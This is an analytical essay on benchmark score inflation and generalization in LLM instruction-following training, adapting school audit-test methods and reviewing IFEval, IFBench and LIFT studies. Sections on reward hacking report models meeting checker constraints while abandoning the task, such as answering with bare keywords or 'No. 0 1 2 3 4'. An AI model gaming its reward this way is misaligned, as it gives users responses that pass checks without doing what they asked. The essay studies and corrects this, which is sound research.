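Separate audit tests are often unavailable, and pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed self-monitoring tests, which mix audit items in with the ordinary ones, and described five designs for them. Some audit items cover content that the test usually omits, and others present familiar content in an unfamiliar style. If pupils improve much more on the ordinary items, the scores may be inflated.

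| When the audit items enter | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| In the first year, then unchanged | Shows how pupils did before any preparation | The builder has to guess what teachers will exploit, and teachers may spot the items |
| In the first year, in sets that take turns | Harder to prepare for | Needs more items |
| After a few years | Can target habits that teachers have already formed | Nobody knows how earlier pupils would have done on the items |
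| Some in the first year, some later | The early items help to put the later ones on the same scale | Takes up more of the test |
| Later, with a comparison group elsewhere | The comparison group supplies the missing baseline | Costly, and the other group may follow a different curriculum |

Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron tried a simpler version in 1998 for RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, a study of the Kentucky test. The state reused some questions, so they checked whether new questions were harder, relative to reused ones, in the schools with the largest gains. They found no such pattern in reading, but a modest one in three of four comparisons in mathematics. Koretz and Béguin think this probably understates the inflation, because the new questions resembled the old ones. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials of tests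 with purpose-built audit items, all in mathematics. The items behaved as expected in many cases, despite biases that made inflation harder to detect.

### How far the comparison with schools goes

Developers, like schools, are under pressure to raise published test scores, and they can see which kinds of question recur. In both cases, the score is meant to reflect a much wider range of abilities than the test covers.

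A model tester can give two versions of a model the same prompts, whereas a school study compares this year's fourth-graders with different children from four years earlier. If the tester adds audit items in the third year, they can still get a baseline, which schools lack, by running those items on an archived copy of the first year's model.

The comparison with schools is weaker for reallocation. A school day has a fixed length, so an extra hour of test practice has to replace something. A developer can add training on word limits without removing any other training, so losses elsewhere are possible but not inevitable. Audit tests for models also stop being useful sooner. The national school assessment has remained useful for decades because few schools prepare for it, but developers soon notice a new public benchmark, and IFBench saturated within a year of its release.

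### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, show that preparation can distort comparisons between models even if no test item has leaked. They studied 56 base models, which had learned to predict text but had no later training as assistants. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and their tests were MMLU and GSM8K. The researchers divided them at November 2023, because reports on models from about then onwards begin to mention practices such as including question-answering data in the main training run. They then fitted a formula to the scores:

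accuracy = chance level + a × (log of training compute above a threshold) + θ × (1 if the model is newer, 0 if older)

Here θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of compute. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models gained much more than the newer ones, and θ shrank to half a point on both tests. Scores still rose with compute, so a ceiling on scores doesn't explain why the newer models lost their lead.

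To check this explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created a similar gap by training some of the older models on the task data. These models scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than copies without this training. Training both groups on the data then reduced the gaps to 0.6 points.

They also changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. In the original format, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorized questions can't easily explain the lead. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but didn't necessarily know more.

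Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this with the 1968 Olympics, held at high altitude in Mexico City. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, so the organisers allowed everyone to train at altitude. The researchers likewise regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and recommend giving every model the same, sufficient preparation before comparing them.

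That remedy is hard to apply to the leading commercial models, because a tester needs either the weights or a service that allows further training. It also means the score measures how well a model performs after extra training, which may differ from how it performs for a user today.

### When learning the tested task is a real gain

One objection is that some tested tasks are worth learning. If one developer has trained its model to keep to word limits, giving a rival model the same training before the test would hide a real reason to choose the first model.

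The objection is right when the score is meant to measure performance on the tested tasks themselves and users want those tasks done. For example, a company whose requests nearly all contain word limits should compare the models as they are. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues are right when the tested task is a proxy for something else, as multiple-choice questions are for knowledge. Their adjustment also suits a company choosing a base model that it will train for the task anyway.

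Instruction-following tests measure some skills that users want in themselves, such as keeping to a word limit, but readers also take success on them as a sign that a model will follow other instructions. A tester can check the second separately by adding an audit test with constraint types that none of the models have practised. Because the models are equally unprepared for the audit, the tester doesn't need to retrain them first to make the comparison fair.

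### Choosing an audit test and matching its difficulty

The audit test should draw its tasks from the same population as the published test. The builder can look for constraint types that appear in the blueprint but not in public tests or training sets, and keep them private until both versions of the model have taken the audit test.

A lower score on the new test doesn't by itself show that a model has overfit (learned features of the published test that don't carry over). Suppose a model scores 90% on the published test and 60% on the new one. If models that prepared for neither test average 70% and 40%, the new test is 30 points harder for them too, so the gap is no evidence of overfitting.

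Differences in difficulty between tests can distort gains as well as scores. Suppose a model improves from 50% to 60% on a hard test and from 90% to 94% on an easy one. In percentage points, the gain is larger on the hard test (10 against 4). In odds, it is larger on the easy test (a factor of 1.74 against 1.5). Neither scale is obviously correct, but the choice matters much less if the model's starting scores on the two tests are about the same.

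To match the tests, the builder can pilot perhaps 60 fresh constraint types on reference models that weren't trained for either test, then choose 25 with about the same average pass rate and spread as the published types. The evaluated model's results shouldn't influence this choice. If the builder picked types that the model happened to fail, the audit test would look harder for that model than it really is.

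Reference models that predate the published test are usually weaker than current models, so the builder should check the match separately for the weakest and strongest reference models available.

### Comparing the two gains

In a hypothetical example, a developer updates its chat assistant and runs the old and new versions on two tests of 500 prompts each. The published test has 25 constraint types, and the audit test has 25 new ones matched for difficulty.

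| Test | Old version | New version | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published types | 70% | 90% | 20 points | 15.2 to 24.8 |
| Matched fresh types | 68% | 73% | 5 points | −0.6 to 10.6 |
| Difference between the gains | | | 15 points | 7.6 to 22.4 |

The scores of the new version differ by 17 points, but the old version already scored 2 points lower on the fresh types. Comparing the gains removes that starting difference. If the four results are independent, the standard error of the fresh gain is:

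√(0.68 × 0.32/500 + 0.73 × 0.27/500) = 2.9 points

The gain is therefore 5 points, give or take 5.6. For the published types, the same formula gives a standard error of 2.4 points. Combining the two gives the standard error of the difference:

√(2.4² + 2.9²) = 3.8 points

The developer can conclude that the new version is better at the published types and that most of this improvement didn't carry over to the fresh ones. The interval for the gain on fresh types includes both zero and 10 points, so the developer can't rule out progress on them or say that exactly a quarter of the gain carried over. The data fit anything from none of it to about half.

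The result also doesn't show why the gains differ. Training to the test is a likely cause, but any kind of training may improve performance more on the published types. The developer can check its training data, but outsiders would need other evidence and can't infer from this result that test items leaked.

The 20-point gain on the published types is real too. If each request has one constraint, the published types make up 30% of requests, and the fresh types represent the rest, success across all requests has risen by 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 points. That is a useful improvement, but less than half the gain on the published test.

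### Pairing and constraint types

The calculation above does not account for both versions answering the same prompts. Suppose the new version passes 60 fresh prompts that the old one failed, and fails 35 that the old one passed. The net gain is still 25 prompts, or 5 points, but the paired standard error is only 1.9 points. The interval becomes 1.2 to 8.8 points, which is evidence of some progress on these types.

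Accounting for clustering by constraint type widens the interval, whereas pairing narrows it. The new version may have improved a lot on some fresh types and got worse on others, so another set of 25 could have given a different average. If the gain varies between types with a standard deviation of 15 points, the choice of types adds a standard error of 15/√25, or 3 points. Combined with the unpaired standard error of 2.9, this makes about 4.2, so the fresh gain is 5 points, give or take 8.2. Even with pairing, the interval would run from about −2 to 12 points.

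The comparison between the gains also becomes less certain. The question is whether the gain on the published types extends to others, so those types are treated as fixed and only the fresh types add error. The standard error of the difference rises from 3.8 to about 4.8 points, and its interval widens to roughly 5.5 to 24.5. The developer can still say that the published gain is larger, but knows less precisely how much larger.

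### Losses elsewhere

A model can improve on both tests and still get worse at other skills. The developer should test the old and new versions on skills that the training didn't target, especially those that compete with the trained ones. A model trained to keep responses short may leave out facts, and one trained to include keywords may write worse prose. Checking the length of responses and whether they still do the task can expose the kind of collapse that Goldstein and colleagues found when they trained a model with checkers alone.

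It helps to choose these checks before seeing the results. Ten independent checks at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one statistically significant change even if nothing has changed. A surprising loss is therefore a reason to run that check again on new prompts. A check with only 50 prompts, on the other hand, could easily miss a real loss of 10 points.

### Checking against real use

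Koretz told Education Week that parents care about "whether your kids can read", rather than how well they do on the state test. Although an audit test is still a test, it comes closer to measuring this than one everyone has prepared for. A company can also check whether the update helps its users by randomly giving some of them the old version and the rest the new one over the same few weeks.

The most direct measure is the share of requests in which the assistant meets every stated constraint. The company draws requests at random from both groups and has people check the constraints without knowing which version wrote each response. It needs about 1,100 responses from each version, ideally each to a different user, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 80%.

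Follow-up messages are easier to count. If users write corrections such as "I said 100 words" less often with the new version than with the old one, the assistant has probably improved. Detecting a fall in corrections from 20% to 19% of conversations takes about 25,000 conversations per version, which is feasible for a popular app. But users also stop correcting an assistant when they give up on it, so the company should check whether they abandon more requests with the new version.

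These results can also reveal a fault in the audit test. In the invented example, the two tests predict a rise of 9.5 points across users' requests. If the labelled sample shows a rise of only 2 points, with a margin of error small enough to rule out 9.5, the fresh types probably don't represent what the published test leaves out, or the weights are wrong. A company that has released several updates can check which test better predicted the changes its users experienced, although four or five updates are too few to rule out a lucky match.

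## What controlled training experiments show about generalization

When a model's score rises, outsiders can only guess what it was trained on. Researchers who train a model themselves can hold some constraint types out of training, then test the model on them to see whether the training generalizes to unfamiliar constraints.

### IFBench and its forerunner

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced a second test with the same structure as IFEval but none of its constraint types. Six models scored between 19.4% and 34.5% on it, and the paper concluded that models "generally overfit to IFEval".

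IFBench applies the same idea on a larger scale. Pyatkin and colleagues sorted its 58 constraint types into seven groups, such as counting, copying and sentence structure. They made 300 prompts by adding one or two constraints to unreleased requests from WildChat. For training, they combined the 29 types in IFTrain with IFEval's 25. Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 training prompts, with the checkers' results as the reward.

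"Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following" reports that training on 54 constraint types raised an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. The starting scores are those of the finished Tülu 3 model, but the training began from an earlier version that scored 81.1 and 25.5. The paper's tables also give the trained model 44.6 on IFBench; 45.9 is the score of a different model based on Qwen2.5. From the actual starting point, the gains are 11.1 points on IFEval and 19.1 on IFBench. The training therefore helped a lot with IFBench's 58 other constraint types, although a few of those are near copies of training types.

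### Which kinds of practice carried over

Pyatkin and colleagues tested how changes to the training data affect instruction following. Training on values outside the test's range gave worse results on IFEval than training on the test's own range, but training on a wider range that included the test's values did as well, and often better. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt also gave better results than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts have at most two.

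Another experiment left one category of IFEval's constraints out of the training. Leaving out length or keyword constraints hurt the IFEval score most, while leaving out constraints on capital letters or format hardly mattered. But the starting model had the least room to improve on capitals and format. It already met 94.2% of the format constraints and 82.9% of those on capitals, compared with 79.3% for keywords and 68.6% for length. The result therefore doesn't show that models learn to follow capitals and format constraints by training on other kinds.

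The choice of training method mattered much more on familiar constraints than on new ones. Using the same prompts and checkers, the researchers compared reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Reinforcement learning led by 10 points on IFEval (89.7 to 79.7) but by only 1.3 on IFBench (30.6 to 29.3). With 300 prompts, the standard error of the IFBench difference is about 3.7 points if the two models' scores are treated as independent. A developer who compared the methods only on IFEval would expect a large advantage that doesn't appear on IFBench.

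Skill also carried over unevenly between single requests and conversations. In IFBench's conversational version, the model has to rewrite an earlier answer, written without the constraint, so that it complies. A Qwen2.5 model trained only on single requests scored 71.7 on these rewrites, slightly above the 68.6 of a copy trained on conversations. On single requests, the first model scored 45.9 and the copy trained on conversations scored only 34.7.

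### Whether the gap shows overfitting

Models do far worse on IFBench than on IFEval, even though both benchmarks use the same sort of task and scoring. Pyatkin and colleagues argue from this that most models overfit to IFEval. But they also chose IFBench's constraints to be hard, so the gap reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty.

Results within IFBench suggest that difficulty accounts for much of it. Before the extra training, the Tülu model had practised neither counting nor word-choice constraints. It met 45.3% of the counting constraints but only 7.0% of the word-choice ones, such as using only words with a prime number of letters. Familiarity may still explain part of the difference, because some counting constraints resemble IFEval's length limits.

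Training multiplied the model's odds of passing by about 2.8 on IFEval and 2.4 on IFBench, so most of the improvement, measured in odds, carried over to IFBench. These gains are better evidence about overfitting than the gap between the two benchmarks, and they don't suggest severe overfitting.

A crossover experiment would remove the problem of difficulty. The researcher splits the constraint types into two halves at random and trains one copy of a model on each half. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

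| Model | First half of the types | Second half of the types |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64% | 60% |
| Copy trained on the first half | 90% | 70% |
| Copy trained on the second half | 66% | 86% |

The average is 62% before training. After training, it is 88% on practised types and 68% on unpractised ones, gains of 26 and 6 points. Each half counts once as practised and once as unpractised, so the comparison is fair even if one half is harder.

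### When the model satisfies the checker and neglects the task

As the Tülu model improved on IFBench, its score on the chat test AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5 to 21.3, and its scores on mathematics and knowledge tests fell by one to two points. Pyatkin and colleagues show one response to a pricing problem that only repeats the required keywords in bold. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

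One run added a second reward from a model trained to predict which responses people prefer. A response that met a constraint earned an extra point if this model rated it highly and lost half a point if it didn't. The AlpacaEval score fell only to 31.6, but the IFBench score rose only to 30, a gain of 4.5 points instead of 19.1. This run may also have been shorter than the main one, so the second reward may not explain the whole difference.

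*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* repeated the training on five small model set-ups. On average, the share of IFBench prompts passed rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while a judge's rating of the responses fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Ratings fell by 1.3 points even on prompts that the model had passed before training, so meeting new constraints doesn't fully explain the decline.

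To protect the quality of the answer, the same study proposes a reward that also depends on how probable the response would be without the user's constraints. A response earns a bonus if the original model gives it at least as high a probability as its own constrained answer, but earns nothing if it is more probable than the model's unconstrained answer. The upper limit is necessary because endless repetition is also highly probable. The model trained with this reward passed 34.6% of IFBench prompts and its quality rating stayed at 4.6, but its gain on IFBench was less than half the original gain.

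Large models can show the same pattern. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which met the constraint. Judges gave that response 2 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for its answer to the same request without the constraint.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, measured such shortcuts with trap prompts. In one, the model must write a blog title in double angle brackets, and the prompt shows the word "title" in brackets as a pattern. A model that copies the pattern satisfies a simple checker without writing a title. Adding a judge that checked whether the response fulfilled the user's intent reduced the share of traps the model fell for from 14.5% to 7.6%. The traps did not affect the reward, so the model had no incentive to learn to avoid them.

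A model can also lose some of its ability to learn other skills later. Wei and colleagues found that after training on IFTrain, models more often began their answers to mathematics problems with a result instead of a derivation, and they solved fewer problems even once in 32 attempts. When one of these models was then trained on mathematics, the share of problems with both right and wrong attempts fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps. With this training method, a model learns only from such problems, so it had little left to learn from. They ran each set-up only once, so another run might have gone differently.

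### The LIFT comparison

Goldstein and colleagues compared IFTrain with LIFT-Train, the training set that accompanies their own document-drafting test. Its reward includes a judge's verdict on whether each section covers the required content. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on each set for 180 steps and report these changes in points:

| Test | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
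| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

Each training set helped most on the tests it resembled. Training on IFTrain shortened the median response from 114 words to 28.5. At that point, 28.5% of responses scored at least 0.8 out of 1 with fewer than 30 words. With LIFT-Train, the median stayed above 380 words, and no response under 30 words scored 0.8 or higher after training.

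Goldstein and colleagues present the last two rows as evidence that LIFT-Train generalizes better, but they give no error bars. If the model's results before and after training differ on a fifth of the prompts, the standard error of a change is about 1.1 points on AdvancedIF's 1,645 prompts and 1.3 on ComplexBench's 1,150. All four changes are smaller than two standard errors, and three are smaller than one. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* found standard deviations of up to 2.5 points on part of AdvancedIF and 1.6 on ComplexBench just from repeating the evaluation. The 2.7-point difference between the two training sets on AdvancedIF is larger, but it comes from one training run per set. The collapse in length is much stronger evidence of harm.

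The 39.9-point gain also calls for caution, because one generator made both the training and test tasks, and the same scoring function supplied the reward and the test scores. Its judge accepts more than half of the responses that people reject, so the model may partly have learned what the judge accepts. Goldstein and colleagues built one of the two training sets, and they trained on IFTrain without the preference reward that Pyatkin and colleagues recommend adding. As a control, they used a version of LIFT-Train with IFEval-style prompts and no outline. Response length didn't collapse there either, which suggests that the content reward rather than the document format prevented the collapse.

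A second experiment, on the larger Qwen3-32B, is more informative about transfer. Training only on tasks with an outline raised the score on tasks without one from 0.604 to 0.805, while training on both kinds raised it to 0.896. Training on outline tasks alone therefore produced about 69% of the gain from training on both. Training only on tasks without an outline produced 47% of the corresponding gain on tasks with one.

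### Whether IFBench is new to a model trained on IFTrain

Pyatkin and colleagues call IFBench out-of-domain for a model trained on IFTrain because the two share no constraint types. Goldstein and colleagues consider it in-distribution because they regard IFTrain as an imitation of IFBench's constraints. They therefore disagree about whether the model's 16-point gain reflects generalization or practice on similar constraints.

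Goldstein and colleagues give examples of reward hacking on validation prompts from their IFTrain run. One prompt asks for quotes nested three levels deep, and another forbids repeating any word more than four times. Both constraints are on IFBench's test list, not on the IFTrain list. If the training prompts also included these types, the model was trained on some of the constraint types used in the test. Goldstein and colleagues also say that IFTrain's requests come from WildChat, the source of IFBench's test requests, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues took their training requests from the Tülu 3 data. This discrepancy may only be loose wording, since the Tülu 3 data includes WildChat conversations.

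Researchers could avoid this dispute by stating the distance between constraint types before training. The distance would be the number of features, out of three, on which a test type differs from the nearest training type. The features are the unit the constraint applies to (such as letters, words or sentences), the operation it requires (such as counting, placing or copying), and the kind of scorer that decides whether a response passes (a checker or a judge).

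| Test constraint | Nearest type in IFTrain | What differs | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keyword as a given word of a given sentence | The same constraint | Only the values | 0 |
| Copy the text between two word positions | Copy the text between two character positions | Unit | 1 |
| Nest brackets five levels deep | Put every word in square brackets | Unit and operation | 2 |
| List the shortest hike first (from AdvancedIF) | Start the response with a given word | Unit, operation and scorer | 3 |

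Two people should assign the distances independently, because the nearest type is sometimes debatable. The researchers would then report the gain at each distance instead of a single figure for "unseen" constraints. They could also check the distance scale by training a small model on one type at a time and seeing which other types it gets better at, as long as they use a different model for the main experiment.

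The five set-ups in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* suggest that training helps more on constraints similar to the trained ones. After training with checkers alone, the Tülu model improved from 51.4 to 55.4 on ComplexBench's format constraints, which are closest to the training types, but fell from 58.9 to 50.0 on its "utility" constraints. Results also varied between models. On nine measures across three judged tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter model without written reasoning got worse on every measure, while a 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning improved on six.

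### Small changes to familiar prompts

New constraint types are a large step away from the training data. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (December 2025) tests much smaller changes. For each of IFEval's 541 prompts, a language model wrote nine "cousin" prompts. Three rephrase the original, three add a harmless extra constraint that doesn't count towards the score, and three change the constraint's values or the task. For example, "at least 400 words" becomes "around 450 words". A second model, which could read the checkers' code, filtered out faulty prompts.

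The reliable@k measure counts a success only if the model passes all k prompts in a group. Across 46 models, scores with k = 10 were well below ordinary IFEval accuracy. GPT-5 fell from 95.9% to 78.4%, and the small Qwen3-0.6B from 58.0% to 22.2%. The models' ranking also changed. Gemma-3-27B was 17th among the 26 open models on IFEval but 7th on the stricter measure.

These drops are less alarming than they look, because requiring a model to pass ten prompts instead of one gives it more chances to fail. If GPT-5 passed each prompt 95.9% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten in only 66% of groups. It actually did so in 78.4%, because its failures cluster in certain groups. GPT-5 passed both the original and a rephrased version in 93.3% of groups, so it passed at least 93.3% of those rephrased prompts. That is at most 2.6 points below its score on the originals,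 so memorized wording can explain little of its IFEval score. The strict measure is still useful to someone who needs a model to work every time, however a customer phrases a request.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B on more variants of IFEval's prompts, after removing exact matches with the test. Its score for all ten prompts rose above 45%, while training on general instructions lowered it slightly. But the new training prompts were variants of the same 541 originals as the test prompts, so the result shows how well a model can prepare for these prompts and provides little evidence about others.

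### Training with richer instructions

Several newer studies trained on judged constraints as well as checkable ones and found larger gains than LIFT-Train's on outside tests. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts with expert rubrics. Its score on AdvancedIF, whose rubrics other people wrote, rose by 8.4 points, which is far too large a gain to be sampling noise. Its score on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, rose by 10.1 points, and the share of conversations in which it kept to earlier instructions rose from 23.6% to 45.7%.

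Guo and colleagues treat IFEval as familiar to their models and FollowBench as new. FollowBench adds constraints one at a time and is scored partly by a judge. Their training raised IFEval scores by 2.2 to 11.1 points and FollowBench scores by 1.0 to 4.2. In each of the four models, the FollowBench gain was between a third and just over half of the IFEval gain. The tests use different scales, so these fractions only roughly indicate how much of the improvement transferred.

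Ren and colleagues had a model write increasingly difficult instructions for a copy of itself to follow. After three rounds, five models had gained 2.2 to 5.1 points on IFEval and 3.7 to 6.3 on AgentIF, which uses long instructions for agents. The gains weren't concentrated on IFEval, perhaps because the instructions kept changing. When the model writing the instructions stayed fixed, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 75.9 on IFEval instead of 78.6.

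Researchers disagree about whether training on varied instructions causes generalization. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) used artificial symbolic tasks and found that models handled unseen instructions only after training on a large, varied set. With the amount of data fixed, adding kinds of instruction helped more than adding examples of each kind. But Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Precision over Diversity*, found that training only on checkable constraints generalized better than training on a mixture of checkable constraints and ones scored by a judge. They attribute this to the accuracy of the reward. The two findings are compatible if variety helps only when the scorer grades most responses correctly, since a lenient judge also rewards failures.

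### Which level of novelty each experiment tested

These experiments differ in what was new to the model, which ranges from a number in a familiar constraint to a different kind of instruction. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which training on combined constraints also helped with combinations the model hadn't been trained on.

| What was new | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Pyatkin and colleagues, separate value ranges | Lower IFEval scores than with the test's own range |
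| Wording | *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, rephrased prompts | GPT-5 lost at most 2.6 points per prompt |
| Topic | Goldstein and colleagues, LIFT-Train | +39.9 points on LIFT-Bench |
| Combination | The 2024 study described in *MDP-GRPO* | Improvement on new combinations |
| Scope of the constraints | Goldstein and colleagues, with and without outlines | 47% to 69% of the gain carried over |
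| Constraint type | Pyatkin and colleagues, IFBench | +19.1 points, with some near copies |
| Kind of instruction, checker reward | Goldstein and colleagues, IFTrain | −1.8 points on AdvancedIF, within noise |
| Kind of instruction, rubric reward | Mehta and colleagues | +8.4 points on AdvancedIF |

The last two rows differ in the model and the training prompts as well as the reward, so they can't show that rubrics caused the better result. To test that, a researcher would have to train copies of one model on the same prompts, score one copy's responses with checkers and the other's with rubrics, and repeat each run several times. The trained models in the table also have at most 32 billion parameters, and a leading commercial model may generalize better from the same training. Outsiders can't test this because they don't control how such a model is trained.
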